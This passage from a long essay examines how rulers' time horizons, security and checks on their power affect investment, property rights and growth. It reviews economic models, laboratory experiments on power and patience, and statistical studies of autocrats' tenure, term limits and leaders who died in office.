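*A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024) models a dictator who can invest in lasting infrastructure but faces a threat from the middle class. Investment creates skilled jobs, and parents pay for more schooling so that their children can compete for them. Some of those children acquire democratic values at school and become more willing to protest. More protesters make each protest more likely to succeed, which encourages others to join. The dictator therefore invests heavily while the country is poor and has few potential protesters, then invests less as it develops,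 and the economy settles at a middling level.

Park then varies how many periods ahead the dictator looks. Among dictators who face this threat and look at least two periods ahead, each extra period lowers the level at which the economy settles. New infrastructure brings in revenue fairly soon, while democracy threatens the revenue of every later period. A dictator who looks further ahead counts more of that later revenue.

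The result doesn't hold for every short-sighted ruler. A dictator who looks only one period ahead ignores that infrastructure lasts, and he may let the economy run down where others would build it up. The result also depends on the threat from the middle class. If educated people are no more willing to protest than anyone else, the dictator either develops the economy fully or lets it decay, depending on the cost of investment and the stability of his regime.

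Park suggests that this may help explain why South Korea's military rulers, who had to change the constitution to stay in power, developed their country while the Kim dynasty kept North Korea poor. The two countries differed in so many other ways, from their allies to their economic systems, that the comparison can't show much about time horizons.

### When growth protects the ruler

Growth can also make a ruler safer. In a richer country, he has more money to buy off generals, businessmen and others who might overthrow him. If his risk of being removed falls as the country's capital grows, he can lengthen his time horizon by investing.

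Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year. He can carry on as he is, or give up half of this for fifteen years to build up the country. If he stays in power that long, he will then collect 20 a year and his risk of removal will fall to 2% a year. If his present risk is 10% a year, building is worth about 87 to him and carrying on about 79, so he builds. If it is 15%, building is worth about 49 and carrying on about 57, so he carries on, because he is too likely to lose power before the investment pays off.

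When a ruler's risk of losing power depends on the country's capital every year, there is a threshold level of capital. Below it, he expects to lose power soon, so he plunders. The country's roads and factories then wear out, which makes him less safe and gives him even more reason to plunder. Above it, he invests, which makes him safer and gives him more reason to invest again. Two equally patient rulers can end up in opposite positions because one inherited a slightly richer country. A modest amount of foreign aid would not rescue the poorer country, because its capital would still be below the threshold and its ruler would have a little more to take.

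A ruler above the threshold may still make his subjects save and work more than is good for them, because he values safety that they don't share. The ruler with a 10% risk builds mainly for his own safety. If the programme doubled his income but left his risk at 10%, it would be worth only about 55 to him, and he would refuse it.

A ruler with more to lose invests more when growth protects him and less when it endangers him. Which effect growth has probably depends partly on what he builds. A port or an office block can enrich his allies, while schools and rural roads may do more for his opponents. He may build the port and neglect the schools, and it would be hard to tell from this whether he was far-sighted.

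### Whom the ruler has to please

Real rulers need soldiers, officials and party bosses, whose help the models so far mostly leave out. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone who has, or could gain, some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep.

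Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend. He can divide it among the supporters he needs to stay in power, or spend it on a clinic system worth 2 to every citizen. If he needs ten supporters, each would get 10 from the division, so he has no political reason to build clinics. If he needs a hundred, each would get only 1, so clinics are the better way to keep their support. This result doesn't depend on his patience or his risk of removal.

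A ruler's coalition is more loyal when he can choose its members from a larger selectorate. If he picked his ten supporters from a thousand candidates, any of them who helps a rival into power has only about a 1% chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. They will stay with him for modest gifts, and he can keep the rest of the money. If there were only twenty candidates, a defector would have an even chance, and the ruler would have to treat his supporters much better. Far-sighted supporters can make matters worse, because they value their places more and will accept less each year to keep them.

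A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate can thus give a ruler a long time horizon but little reason to invest in public goods. This is another possible explanation for why Duvalier neglected Haiti's roads. He may have feared what people would do with them, or he may not have needed the support of anyone who used them.

Debs describes a related model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, in which the selectorate is a clique around the leader. They argue that growth follows when the clique can replace a bad leader fairly easily without losing its own privileged position. If its members would lose that position with him, they have to protect him however badly he governs. A leader whose clique can safely replace him has a less secure job, and may govern better because of it, since the threat of dismissal depends on how he governs, as it does with Hamilton's voters.

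This check is still limited, because the clique only has to care about its own income and may be content with growth that does nothing for the poor.

### What frightened people don't tell him

All these models assume that the ruler knows his own situation. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that dictators often don't, a problem he named the dictator's dilemma. Repression makes opposition more dangerous to express and therefore harder for the ruler to detect. He can't easily tell a loyal general from a frightened one, and in Wintrobe's account he responds partly by overpaying people whose support he needs.

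Frightened people give a ruler poor evidence about his risk of removal, which makes his time horizon a less reliable guide to what he will do. A safe ruler who suspects everyone may plunder as if he were about to lose power, while one who wrongly feels safe may start a thirty-year programme a month before a coup.

The dilemma also affects how the ruler judges policies. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that his farm plan is failing, and ten officials tell him that all is well. If each official would independently report a failure half the time, he should lower his estimate to about 0.1%. If each is so frightened that he would report a failure only 5% of the time, the ruler should lower it only to about 37%. A ruler who overestimates his officials' honesty will be too confident in the plan, and the longer he means to continue with it, the more damage his mistake can do.

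Some rulers deliberately make their governments less competent. In Debs's models, the main threat to a dictator comes from able insiders, since an opposition can rally around an official who has shown that he can govern. The dictator can prevent this by moving officials around often and unpredictably, as the Mughal and Ottoman rulers did. Even if the dictator is secure, his officials then have the short time horizons of roving bandits, with little reason to develop a province they may leave next year.

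A ruler may even gain from wasting money himself. If he governs efficiently, only a very capable insider would expect to profit from replacing him, so an insider who calls for his removal is probably capable. If he governs badly, everyone around him wants him gone. Citizens then can't tell which insiders are capable and which are merely dissatisfied, so they are less willing to risk a revolt for any of them.

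### Rulers who want more than revenue

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that Olson had understood what dictators want. In a review quoted in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?*, he wrote that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or something stranger, rather than revenue. He also thought a settled ruler might resist liberalisation more fiercely than a roving bandit, because the settled ruler has more to lose if a richer and freer people overthrow him.

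Robinson and Park have since put versions of the second objection into models. Olson partly answers the first. He thought that dictators spend most of what they take on armies, prestige and territory, and never claimed that they want revenue for its own sake. In Olson's account, Stalin found a way to take a larger share of national output than any earlier kind of regime, and used it to make the Soviet Union a superpower. A ruler who wants tanks needs steel and people to make it, so he has some reason to protect the economy that supplies them.

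That answer applies better to rulers who want power over other countries than to those who want power over their own people. Farmers who own their land may produce more tax revenue than farmers on collectives, yet a ruler may prefer collectives because they are easier to control. Olson's tax rate no longer limits such a ruler, who will give up revenue and let his subjects go hungry if he gets enough control in return.

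Olson's reasoning about time still applies to a ruler who values control. Suppose collectivisation costs him 50 in lost revenue this year and gives him control that he values at 3 a year from then on. If he is insecure, he values that control at about 17 in total and leaves the farmers alone. If he is secure, he values it at about 61 and forces them into collectives. In the mill example, security led the same ruler to spare the mill because he wanted the tax from it.

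## Laboratory experiments on power and patience

The economic models take a ruler's patience as given, but power itself may change how much he cares about later consequences. If power makes people impulsive, a ruler's time horizon shrinks as his power grows, even if his throne is safe. If it makes them patient, he is less likely to loot and more likely to start long projects that nobody can stop. Psychologists can test this by giving power to randomly chosen people and then asking everyone to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

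### Two predictions

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory of power. They argued that powerful people have plenty of resources and face little interference from others, so they notice rewards and act on their desires, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. If so, a powerful person who can have money today should find it hard to wait.

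The social distance theory of power, which Joe Magee and Pamela Smith published in 2013, leads to the opposite prediction. Powerful people depend less on others and so feel more distant from them, and people tend to think abstractly about things that feel distant. In a choice between $120 now and $200 in a year, the amount is the central feature and the delay is a practical detail. Someone who thinks abstractly should therefore give more weight to the amount and wait for the $200.

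The theories leave room for different predictions about power and patience. Duan, Wu and Sun (2017), in *Do the Powerful Discount the Future Less?*, used approach-inhibition theory to predict that powerful people would be more patient. They reasoned that people with little power worry about losses, and that giving up money they could have today feels like a loss, whereas powerful people think about the gain. If psychologists can use the same theory to predict either more patience or less, an experiment can't do much to refute it.

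### Managers, workers and $120

Joshi and Fast (2013), in *Power and Reduced Temporal Discounting*, recruited 73 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told participants they had each joined a four-person online team, and randomly assigned them to be managers or workers. The manager would choose the workers' tasks, such as arithmetic or word puzzles, and the workers would have no say. Before the team started, everyone filled in questionnaires.

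One questionnaire was about a lottery prize. Participants made nine choices between $120 at once and another sum in a year's time, which ranged from $113 to $240. Most people take the $120 when the later sum is small and prefer to wait once it is large enough. The point where they switch gives their discount rate, k:

k = (A/V − 1) / years of delay

Here V is the sum available now, and A is the later sum that the person considers just as good. A higher k means less patience. If someone needs at least $180 in a year to give up $120 now, their k is 180/120 − 1 = 0.5.

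Managers had an average k of 0.43, and workers 0.73. Managers would wait a year for an extra $52, while workers wanted $88, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Are Looking Out For Their Future Selves*. In the formula for rulers, b equals 1/(1+k), so b was about 0.70 for managers and 0.58 for workers. Both are far below the 0.97 of the two example rulers, perhaps partly because people doubt that a stranger will pay them in a year.

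These averages cover only 67 people. Joshi and Fast excluded six others who gave inconsistent answers or did not discount the future at all, which may have removed some of the most patient participants. Joshi and Fast report a 2% probability that a difference this large would occur by chance if power had no effect. But if the two groups were about the same size, their averages and spreads would imply a probability nearer 0.1%. Either the groups were very unequal in size or there is a misprint.

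In two further experiments, students wrote about either a time when they had power over someone or a trip to the grocery store. The last experiment added a group who wrote about a time when they lacked power. It also replaced money with cleaner air, and students chose between 21 days of it now and up to 35 days a year later.

| Reward | Sample | k with power | k in neutral group | k without power |
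|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery prize | 67 | 0.43 | none | 0.73 |
| Gift certificate | 54 | 0.40 | 0.55 | none |
| Cleaner air | 78 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The lottery experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether being a manager made people more patient or being a worker made them less patient. The other two experiments suggest that power made people more patient.

Joshi and Fast think power makes people more patient because it makes them feel closer to their future selves. Someone who sees his future self as almost a stranger has little reason to save for him. Powerful people feel more in control of the future, and their abstract way of thinking may make it seem nearer. To measure this closeness, Joshi and Fast showed students seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair matched how connected they felt to themselves in ten years. Students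 who had written about having power chose pairs with more overlap, and students who chose more overlap discounted the future less. But Joshi and Fast did not assign this feeling of connection at random, so something else could explain its link to patience.

They also surveyed 96 employed people and found that those who felt powerful at work had saved more, even after adjusting for income and age. The causation could easily run the other way, since people with enough savings to quit may feel more powerful at work.

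Even if the explanation is right, it concerns a person's own future. A ruler who feels close to his future self might move money abroad for his old age, which would do nothing for his subjects. Joshi and Fast acknowledge that the effect could depend on who benefits from waiting.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Duan and colleagues found a smaller difference among 78 Chinese students. Those who wrote about having power had an average k of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for those who wrote about someone having power over them. In a survey of 273 company employees, those who felt more powerful discounted slightly less. The correlation was −0.14, so sense of power accounted for about 2% of the variation in patience. Setbacks in life correlated much more strongly with impatience, at 0.41.

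Duan and colleagues then repeated the writing experiment with 40 Han and 40 Tibetan students. Power was associated with greater patience among the Han students but not among the Tibetans, who scored higher on *danbo*, an indifference to fame and wealth. They think that people who care little about money may be patient whether or not they have power. But the groups were so small that the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

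They also suggest that powerful people who could lose their position at any time may do well to take immediate rewards, which is the same argument about removal risk. But they didn't test this, because they measured people's setbacks and not how secure their power was.

In *Does Power Reduce Temporal Discounting?*, a commentary in the journal that had published Joshi and Fast's paper, Zhang and Smith (2018) asked whether power makes people more patient. They had good reason to ask, because small experiments often exaggerate effects. With 67 people, a difference has to be about half the typical spread within a group to be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, only experiments that overestimate it by luck will pass that test, and journals are more likely to publish those.

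The difference Duan and colleagues found among 78 students was about half a standard deviation, which is only just statistically significant in a sample that small. Researchers would need about 800 people, split into two groups, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and none of these experiments analysed more than 80. Power may make people somewhat more patient, but the experiments are too small to show by how much.

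### Risk and overconfidence

A patient person can still be reckless. Joshi and Fast warn that powerful people may take large risks now if they are confident of a reward later. A ruler like that would be more likely to gamble on a huge program like the Great Leap Forward than to loot the treasury.

Much of the evidence that power makes people take risks uses the writing task from *From power to action* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2003), which found that people with power were more likely to take another card in blackjack. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies of why power has this effect. People who felt powerful were more optimistic about dangers and more willing to have unprotected sex. In a negotiation, they also revealed more about what they wanted, which was a risk. Optimism seemed to explain at least part of the link between power and risk-taking.

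Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, questioned the method of having participants write about being powerful, because they may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. To test this, they gave some participants the writing task and others a small amount of real power. Those in the second group each divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could not keep any. Their instructions did not mention power.

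Over 1,600 people took part. When Khademi and colleagues later asked them to pick the purpose of the study from a list and state the hypothesis, 39% of those who had done the writing task got it right, compared with 20% of those in the ticket task. The figure was 7% for people in the ticket task whom the researchers had not asked how powerful they felt.

Khademi and colleagues then measured risk-taking in three ways. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks, and people with power rated themselves 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale. But power had no significant effect in two paid tasks. In one, each pump of a virtual balloon earned a point but might burst the balloon and lose the points from that round. In the other, participants chose between a fixed sum and an even chance of winning $7. Power may therefore affect how people describe themselves more than what they do.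 The effect on self-ratings was not significantly larger when the study's purpose was easier to guess, so Khademi and colleagues did not prove that guessing caused it.

Other findings about power have also replicated poorly. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported, from a study of 42 people, that standing in an expansive pose changed participants' hormones and made them take more financial risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with 200 people, using experimenters who did not know which pose each person had held. The pose made people feel more powerful but had no effect on their risk-taking. FORRT's *Power Posing*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original study, two of which failed and one of which had mixed results. FORRT also lists a failed attempt to show that power makes people worse at seeing things from another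 person's point of view.

In *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022) again found that people who felt powerful took more financial risks, especially when the researchers had also made them feel optimistic. Power may well encourage risk-taking in some settings, but the results from the paid choices in Khademi and colleagues' larger experiment are good reason to expect a small effect.

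In five experiments, Nathanael Fast and colleagues found that people who felt powerful were too sure of their own judgement and lost money as a result (*Power and overconfident decision-making*, 2012). The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they had power. Frightened officials are unlikely to make a dictator feel incompetent, so dictators may be more prone to overconfidence than the participants in these experiments.

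Overconfidence can matter as much as patience for a ruler with a grand plan. A perfectly patient ruler who cares fully about posterity values an endless project at about 33 if he sees a 3% yearly chance of collapse. If overconfidence lowers his estimate to 1%, he values it at 100 and will accept three times the sacrifice.

The evidence that power causes overconfidence is not strong, though. In one of the failed power-posing replications, Richard Ronay and colleagues (2016) also tested whether power increases risk-taking by making people overconfident, and found no evidence of this.

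### Taking other people's money

Selfishness is easier to measure than patience, because researchers can give someone real control over other people's money. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their game, leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and the followers could not refuse. A leader could choose a division that increased his own pay but reduced the group's total. Among 478 people, leaders chose such divisions more often when they had more followers and when they had more options.

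In a second experiment, with 240 people, corruption was highest among leaders with both more power and more testosterone. People who scored high on honesty took less at first, but over time power affected them too. The choices involved real money, and the leaders had actual power instead of recalling a time when they had it, so Khademi and colleagues' main criticisms do not apply. But one team ran both experiments, and the power-posing research is a reason to be wary of hormone results from small samples.

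These leaders may have taken money from their followers without being impatient, because taking it was profitable even for someone who valued next year as much as today, as long as he didn't care about the followers. Power may not have changed their characters either, since a leader with more followers and more options also had more opportunity to take. Followers would lose money either way, but whether power changed the leaders' characters or only gave them more opportunity matters for the claim that secure power improves character.

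Economists have also tested whether people want control for its own sake. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found that people often kept the right to make a decision even when they would have earned more by handing it over. This resembles, on a tiny scale, the ruler who gives up revenue to force farmers into collectives. FORRT lists one replication, from 2016, which succeeded.

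### What an hour in charge leaves out

A Newswise press release about Anderson and Galinsky's studies claimed that the findings applied to heads of state and chief executives, which is a big leap because the participants were students. In Khademi and colleagues' ticket task, each ticket had a one in ten chance of winning a dollar, so a person in power controlled about 50 cents. People in a trial run still rated their feeling of power at over 5 out of 7, so the experiment may have captured what power feels like to them, but with almost nothing at stake.

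Participants also held power only briefly, so they did not have years to get used to being obeyed or to surround themselves with people who never disagreed with them. They could not lose power in a coup or do anything to keep it. Even if power makes people slightly more patient when nothing threatens them, the effect could disappear in a ruler who fears his generals.

The participants' power was never unchecked either. The researchers decided what a manager could do, and they could stop the experiment if something went wrong. In Bendahan and colleagues' study, leaders could ignore their followers, but they could choose only from options the researchers had written.

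The choices involved delays of a year, while rulers' decisions can matter for decades. The lottery result's implications for longer delays depend heavily on the discounting formula. Joshi and Fast's calculation assumes that a benefit t years away has a weight of 1/(1+kt), so a manager would value a benefit of 100 in twenty years at about 10 and a worker would value it at about 6. If the same people discounted at a constant yearly rate, both would value it at less than 0.1. The experiment can't show which formula is closer to the truth, or how either person would weigh a benefit to someone not yet born.

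Finally, most rulers wanted power and beat rivals to get it, but these experiments assign it at random. Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* and again found that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. If the same is true of people who seek high office, many rulers may be overconfident before they gain power. An experiment that makes a random person a manager would miss this, even if it measured the effect of power perfectly.

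## Statistical studies of time in office

People in laboratory experiments hold power for an hour or so, but real rulers can hold it for decades, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya for 42 years. Researchers can use data on real rulers to test Olson's prediction that autocrats who expect to stay in power govern better than those who expect to fall. Nobody records how long rulers expect to last, so researchers usually count the years they have already served, although a man who has ruled for thirty years may have many years left or hardly any.

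### Property under long-serving autocrats

Olson and three colleagues tested the theory themselves in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). Because governments can rob people in many ways, they used six measures of how safe property was between 1969 and 1990. Two were indexes built from ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, and a third was international bankers' rating of the government's credit. The next two were inflation and the black-market premium on foreign currency. The last was the share of a country's money that people kept in banks instead of in cash, since people who don't trust the government or the courts prefer cash.

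Clague and colleagues then compared each country with itself over time, allowing for changes in income. On five of the six measures, property was significantly safer when an autocrat had ruled for longer. Their estimates imply the following changes between a ruler's second year and his twenty-fifth:

| Measure | Autocrat | Autocratic party or family | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money kept in banks | +3.3 points | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
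| International Country Risk Guide index (0–50) | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Business Environmental Risk Intelligence index (0–16) | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Bankers' credit rating (0–100) | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |

The changes for autocrats are in the direction Olson predicted, but most are small. A gain of 1.3 points on a 50-point index would not make a kleptocracy safe for investment.

In the middle column, a party or royal family counts as one ruler for as long as power passes peacefully within it. Mexico's presidents could serve only six years, but the Institutional Revolutionary Party expected to govern much longer. The larger gains in this column suggest that some autocrats plan beyond their own time in office, or that their parties make them do so.

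Tenure also mattered more where the autocrat faced fewer checks. Longer rule was associated with significantly safer property on five measures among autocrats without an effective legislature, but on only one measure among the much smaller group with a partly effective legislature. The difference makes sense if courts and legislatures protect property regardless of the ruler's time horizon, while property owners under an unchecked ruler depend on his self-interest.

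But property rights are a poor measure of the harm a far-sighted ruler can do. Most communist countries were not in the sample, so the results are of little use for understanding rulers who felt secure and used that security to abolish private property.

### Whether years served predict years left

Clague and colleagues treated an autocrat's years in office as a sign of how many he had left. They reasoned that an officer obeys an autocrat mainly because he expects the other officers to obey, and that he expects this more firmly the longer they have all done so. Between 1948 and 1982, autocrats faced a 32% chance of a coup attempt in their first year and 20% in their second. After the sixth year, the chance was below 10% in most years.

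The average risk of losing power can fall like this even if no individual ruler becomes safer. Suppose half of all new autocrats are clumsy and face a 30% risk every year, while the other half are skilled and face 5%. The average risk in the first year is 17.5%. After five years, only 17% of the clumsy rulers are left, compared with 77% of the skilled ones, so the average has fallen to about 9.5%. But each survivor faces the same risk as on the day he took power, and his time horizon has not changed. If skilled rulers also run better courts, property will look safer under long-serving rulers because a larger share of them are skilled, regardless of their time horizons.

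Clague and colleagues tried to control for autocrats' skill by adding the total length of each one's rule to the equation as a rough measure of it. Years served so far were still associated with safer property on five measures, but the association was statistically significant on only three. Total length of rule had no statistically significant effect on any of the five.

Good policy might also keep a ruler in office, which would reverse cause and effect. Clague and colleagues think any bias probably runs in the opposite direction, because an autocrat in danger can survive by seizing property to pay his soldiers. They also checked whether next year's tenure predicted property rights better than last year's, as it should if good policy caused long rule, and found no clear difference. This test is weak because a ruler's tenure rises by one each year, so the two numbers contain almost the same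 information.

Old age is another problem, since a ruler who has served for forty years can't expect forty more. Clague and colleagues reply that even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live for more than five years. This isn't very reassuring, because the insecure ruler in the earlier examples expected to last nearly seven years and still stood to profit from seizing the mill.

### Economic growth and foreign aid

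Kevin Grier and Michael Munger studied economic growth in 134 countries from 1950 to 2003 in *On Democracy, Regime Duration, and Economic Growth* (2006). They found that growth in autocracies rises with the age of the regime for about 35 years and then falls. They estimated that a 35-year-old autocracy grows about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than a new one, but that nearly all of this advantage is gone by the age of 70. Autocracies start with annual growth almost a full percentage point below that of other countries, and they never quite catch up.

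The rise fits Olson's account of a bandit settling in. But Grier and Munger measured the regime's age, not the ruler's time in office, so a general secretary in his first month can count as part of an old regime. They also compared countries with each other, because many never changed their type of government during the period. Old autocracies may differ from young ones in other ways, such as their oil or allies. Leaving out any single country made little difference to the results, so no one success or disaster explains them. Still, their equation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in growth.

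Joseph Wright's *To invest or insure?* tested horizons more indirectly, through what dictators do with foreign aid. Across dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, aid was associated with faster growth when the dictator had a long time horizon and with slower growth when he had a short one.

In a 2012 comment, also called *To Invest or Insure?*, Christopher Kilby and Christopher Kline reran Wright's analysis and found that the benefit of aid under dictators with long horizons depended on two observations, both from Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under these dictators, but it was still associated with slower growth under dictators with short horizons. A long horizon may therefore stop a dictator from wasting aid in ways that damage the economy, without giving him enough reason to use it well.

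### Rulers who stay too long

The strongest evidence against long rule comes from Africa and the Near East. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) covers 58 countries there from 1960 to 2009. Each extra year a ruler stayed in office was associated with annual growth about 0.13 percentage points lower. After twenty years that adds up to 2.6 points a year, more than the sample's average growth rate of about 1.6%. Inflation also rose with time in office. Twenty to twenty-five years of one ruler lowered a country's democracy score by about one point on a scale from −10 to 10.

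The decline in growth was similar when Papaioannou and van Zanden used five-year averages, and somewhat smaller when they added Latin America. The decline was concentrated in young states. In countries with a long history as states, growth did not fall as rulers stayed on, perhaps because older institutions limited the damage rulers could do.

This result and that of Clague and colleagues could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Clague and colleagues assumed that each doubling of a ruler's tenure has the same effect, so most of the improvement comes early, when an autocrat is consolidating his power. Papaioannou and van Zanden assumed that each extra year does the same harm. Neither equation can describe a ruler who improves for ten years and then gets worse, although Papaioannou and van Zanden think this is common. They cite Gaddafi, Mobutu, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Félix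 Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, whose countries mostly did well at first and then declined. They also tried an equation that allowed for a turning point, but it gave no useful results.

Clague and colleagues' remark about desperate autocrats suggests another possibility. If some rulers stay in power by plundering, many of those who last twenty years will be plunderers, and growth will be lower under long-serving rulers even if none of them changed their behavior in office.

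### Why growth might fall

In 2012 Papaioannou and van Zanden offered two explanations. The first was that a dictator's time horizon shrinks as he ages, so he gradually turns from a stationary bandit back into a roving one. The second was the dictator's dilemma, which they think worsens as he replaces independent colleagues with relatives over time.

Their own figures count against the idea that a ruler's horizon shrinks the longer he stays in power. A ruler had about an 89% chance of still being in office a year later, however long he had already served. A constant 11% annual risk of removal means that he can expect about nine more years, whether he took power last month or twenty years ago.

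This doesn't quite rule the explanation out. If some rulers are clumsy and others skilled, the average risk of losing power should fall as the clumsy ones are removed. If it stays level instead, something must be raising the risk for the rulers who remain, and age is an obvious candidate. So individual rulers' time horizons could be shrinking even while the average risk stays constant.

Papaioannou and van Zanden changed their explanation before their article appeared in a journal. The abstract of *The dictator effect* (2014; in print 2015) no longer mentions time horizons, and they instead attribute the effect to poor information and the "winner effect", a change in personality that comes from holding power. The laboratory evidence for such changes is mixed. Decades in power might change personality much more than a laboratory experiment does, but growth statistics can't show whether a ruler's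 character changed or his ministers stopped telling him the truth.

These explanations imply different remedies. If old dictators plunder because they have little time left, letting a son inherit might improve their behaviour. A longer horizon won't help if they govern badly because nobody dares to correct them, and in that case the country needs a new ruler.

To separate the effect of time served from that of a shrinking horizon, researchers need rulers whose time left differs from what their years in office would suggest. They could estimate each ruler's risk of removal from his age, his health and recent coup attempts, then compare rulers who face the same risk but have served for different lengths of time. If growth still fell with years served, shrinking horizons could not be the whole reason. This method is weak because a ruler may not share the researcher's estimate of his chances.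 Heirs and term limits are more useful, because an heir can lengthen a ruler's horizon late in his reign and a term limit can shorten it early.

### Kings and their heirs

A king who names an heir creates a rival, but a king without one is also in danger, because his supporters can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait. If a king is 40 and expects to live to 65, a brother of 38 may well die before him and so has reason to seize the crown now, while a son of 10 can expect to inherit it at 35.

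Primogeniture seems to have made kings safer. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a summary of a later book on the subject, reports that in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, kings under primogeniture faced fewer coups and depositions and reigned longer. Their dynasties also lasted longer, and fewer civil wars broke out when they died. This mattered to ordinary people because a monarch's death often brought civil war or invasion, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

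Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, found that larger families, not just sons, protected European monarchs from being overthrown by their nobles. Male relatives mainly reduced the danger from outside the family, while female relatives also reduced the danger from inside it. A king with many brothers may therefore not always be at greater risk.

These studies can't show that primogeniture alone made the difference, because strong kings were probably better able to impose an orderly succession. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) uses data on more than 1,000 monarchs to dispute the view that European rulers were exceptionally secure compared with Chinese ones.

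Primogeniture lowered a king's risk of removal and gave him a reason to care about what came after him, so both effects should have lengthened his time horizon. But a king's survival in office doesn't show that he governed well, since he could use the extra decades to improve his country or to conquer his neighbour's. Under primogeniture the new monarch might also be a child, a problem that electing a king or passing the crown to a brother mostly avoided.

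### Elected leaders in their last term

Clague and colleagues found little sign that property became safer as elected leaders spent longer in office. But when they compared countries, they found that property was safer in older democracies. New democracies often protected it poorly, and countries that switched between autocracy and democracy tended to protect it better while they were autocracies. Clague and colleagues warn that countries that switched are unusual, with more inequality and political violence than stable democracies.

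Term limits offer a cleaner test of time horizons in a democracy, because the law fixes when a leader must leave and he can't easily change it. In 1995, Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied American governors who served between 1950 and 1986, comparing those who could run again with those who had reached their limit. When a Democratic governor could not run again, taxes and spending were higher and state incomes were lower. They found no such pattern among Republicans, which is hard to explain if a short horizon affects everyone in the same way.

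Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) measured theft more directly, using the Brazilian federal government's audits of how mayors spent federal money in municipalities chosen by lottery. Mayors who could still run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not. Mayors in their final term also had more time to learn how to steal, which may explain part of the difference, although Ferraz and Finan tried to control for experience.

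The Brazilian mayors seem to have behaved as Hamilton expected greedy men to. But a final term both shortens a mayor's time in office and removes the voters' power to punish him. A mayor with ten guaranteed years and no election might steal just as much as one with four. The Brazilian result therefore supports checks on power at least as much as it supports long horizons, and it would be a mistake to use it to defend a president for life.

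### What voters reward

Politicians who seek re-election look ahead only as far as voters do. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American spending on natural disasters with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to neglect preparation and spend on relief after a disaster.

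These voters may not have been impatient. They could see the blankets but not the floods that levees prevented, and they may have doubted that money for preparation would do any good. Jacobs and Matthews found that such doubts explain much of people's reluctance to pay for distant benefits. The effect on politicians is the same whether voters are impatient or badly informed.

Politicians may also delay economic hardship until after an election. Papaioannou and van Zanden found that inflation in Africa and the Near East was lower in the year before an election, which fits an old theory that governments make the economy look healthy just before people vote. They found no similar effect on growth, probably because it is much easier for a government to hold down prices for a few months than to make the country richer.

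## Statistical studies of constraints on rulers

A term limit changes both a leader's time horizon and the checks on him, so other researchers have studied the checks themselves. They compare countries where a parliament, court or party can overrule the leader with countries where nobody can.

A ruler's personal qualities, such as his skill at governing, should affect his country more, for better or worse, when his power is unchecked. This effect is hard to detect in ordinary data because slumps often bring down governments. If growth recovers under the next leader, he may have improved matters, or the slump may have ended on its own.

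### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. A heart attack can end a leader's rule in good times or bad, so a change in growth afterwards is evidence that the leader mattered. They found 105 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. They excluded 28 leaders who were assassinated, since an assassin may act because the country is in trouble, and others for lack of data, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident.

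For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with the average in the five years after. Mozambique had one of the sharpest changes. Income per person fell by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. But his successor also made peace with the country's insurgents, so this case alone is weak evidence of a leader's effect on growth.

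Growth is so erratic that two five-year averages will differ even if nothing important has changed. In these countries, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation is then 6/√5, or 2.7 points, for a five-year average and 2.7 × √2, or 3.8 points, for the difference between two such averages. Squaring this last figure gives a variance of 14.4.

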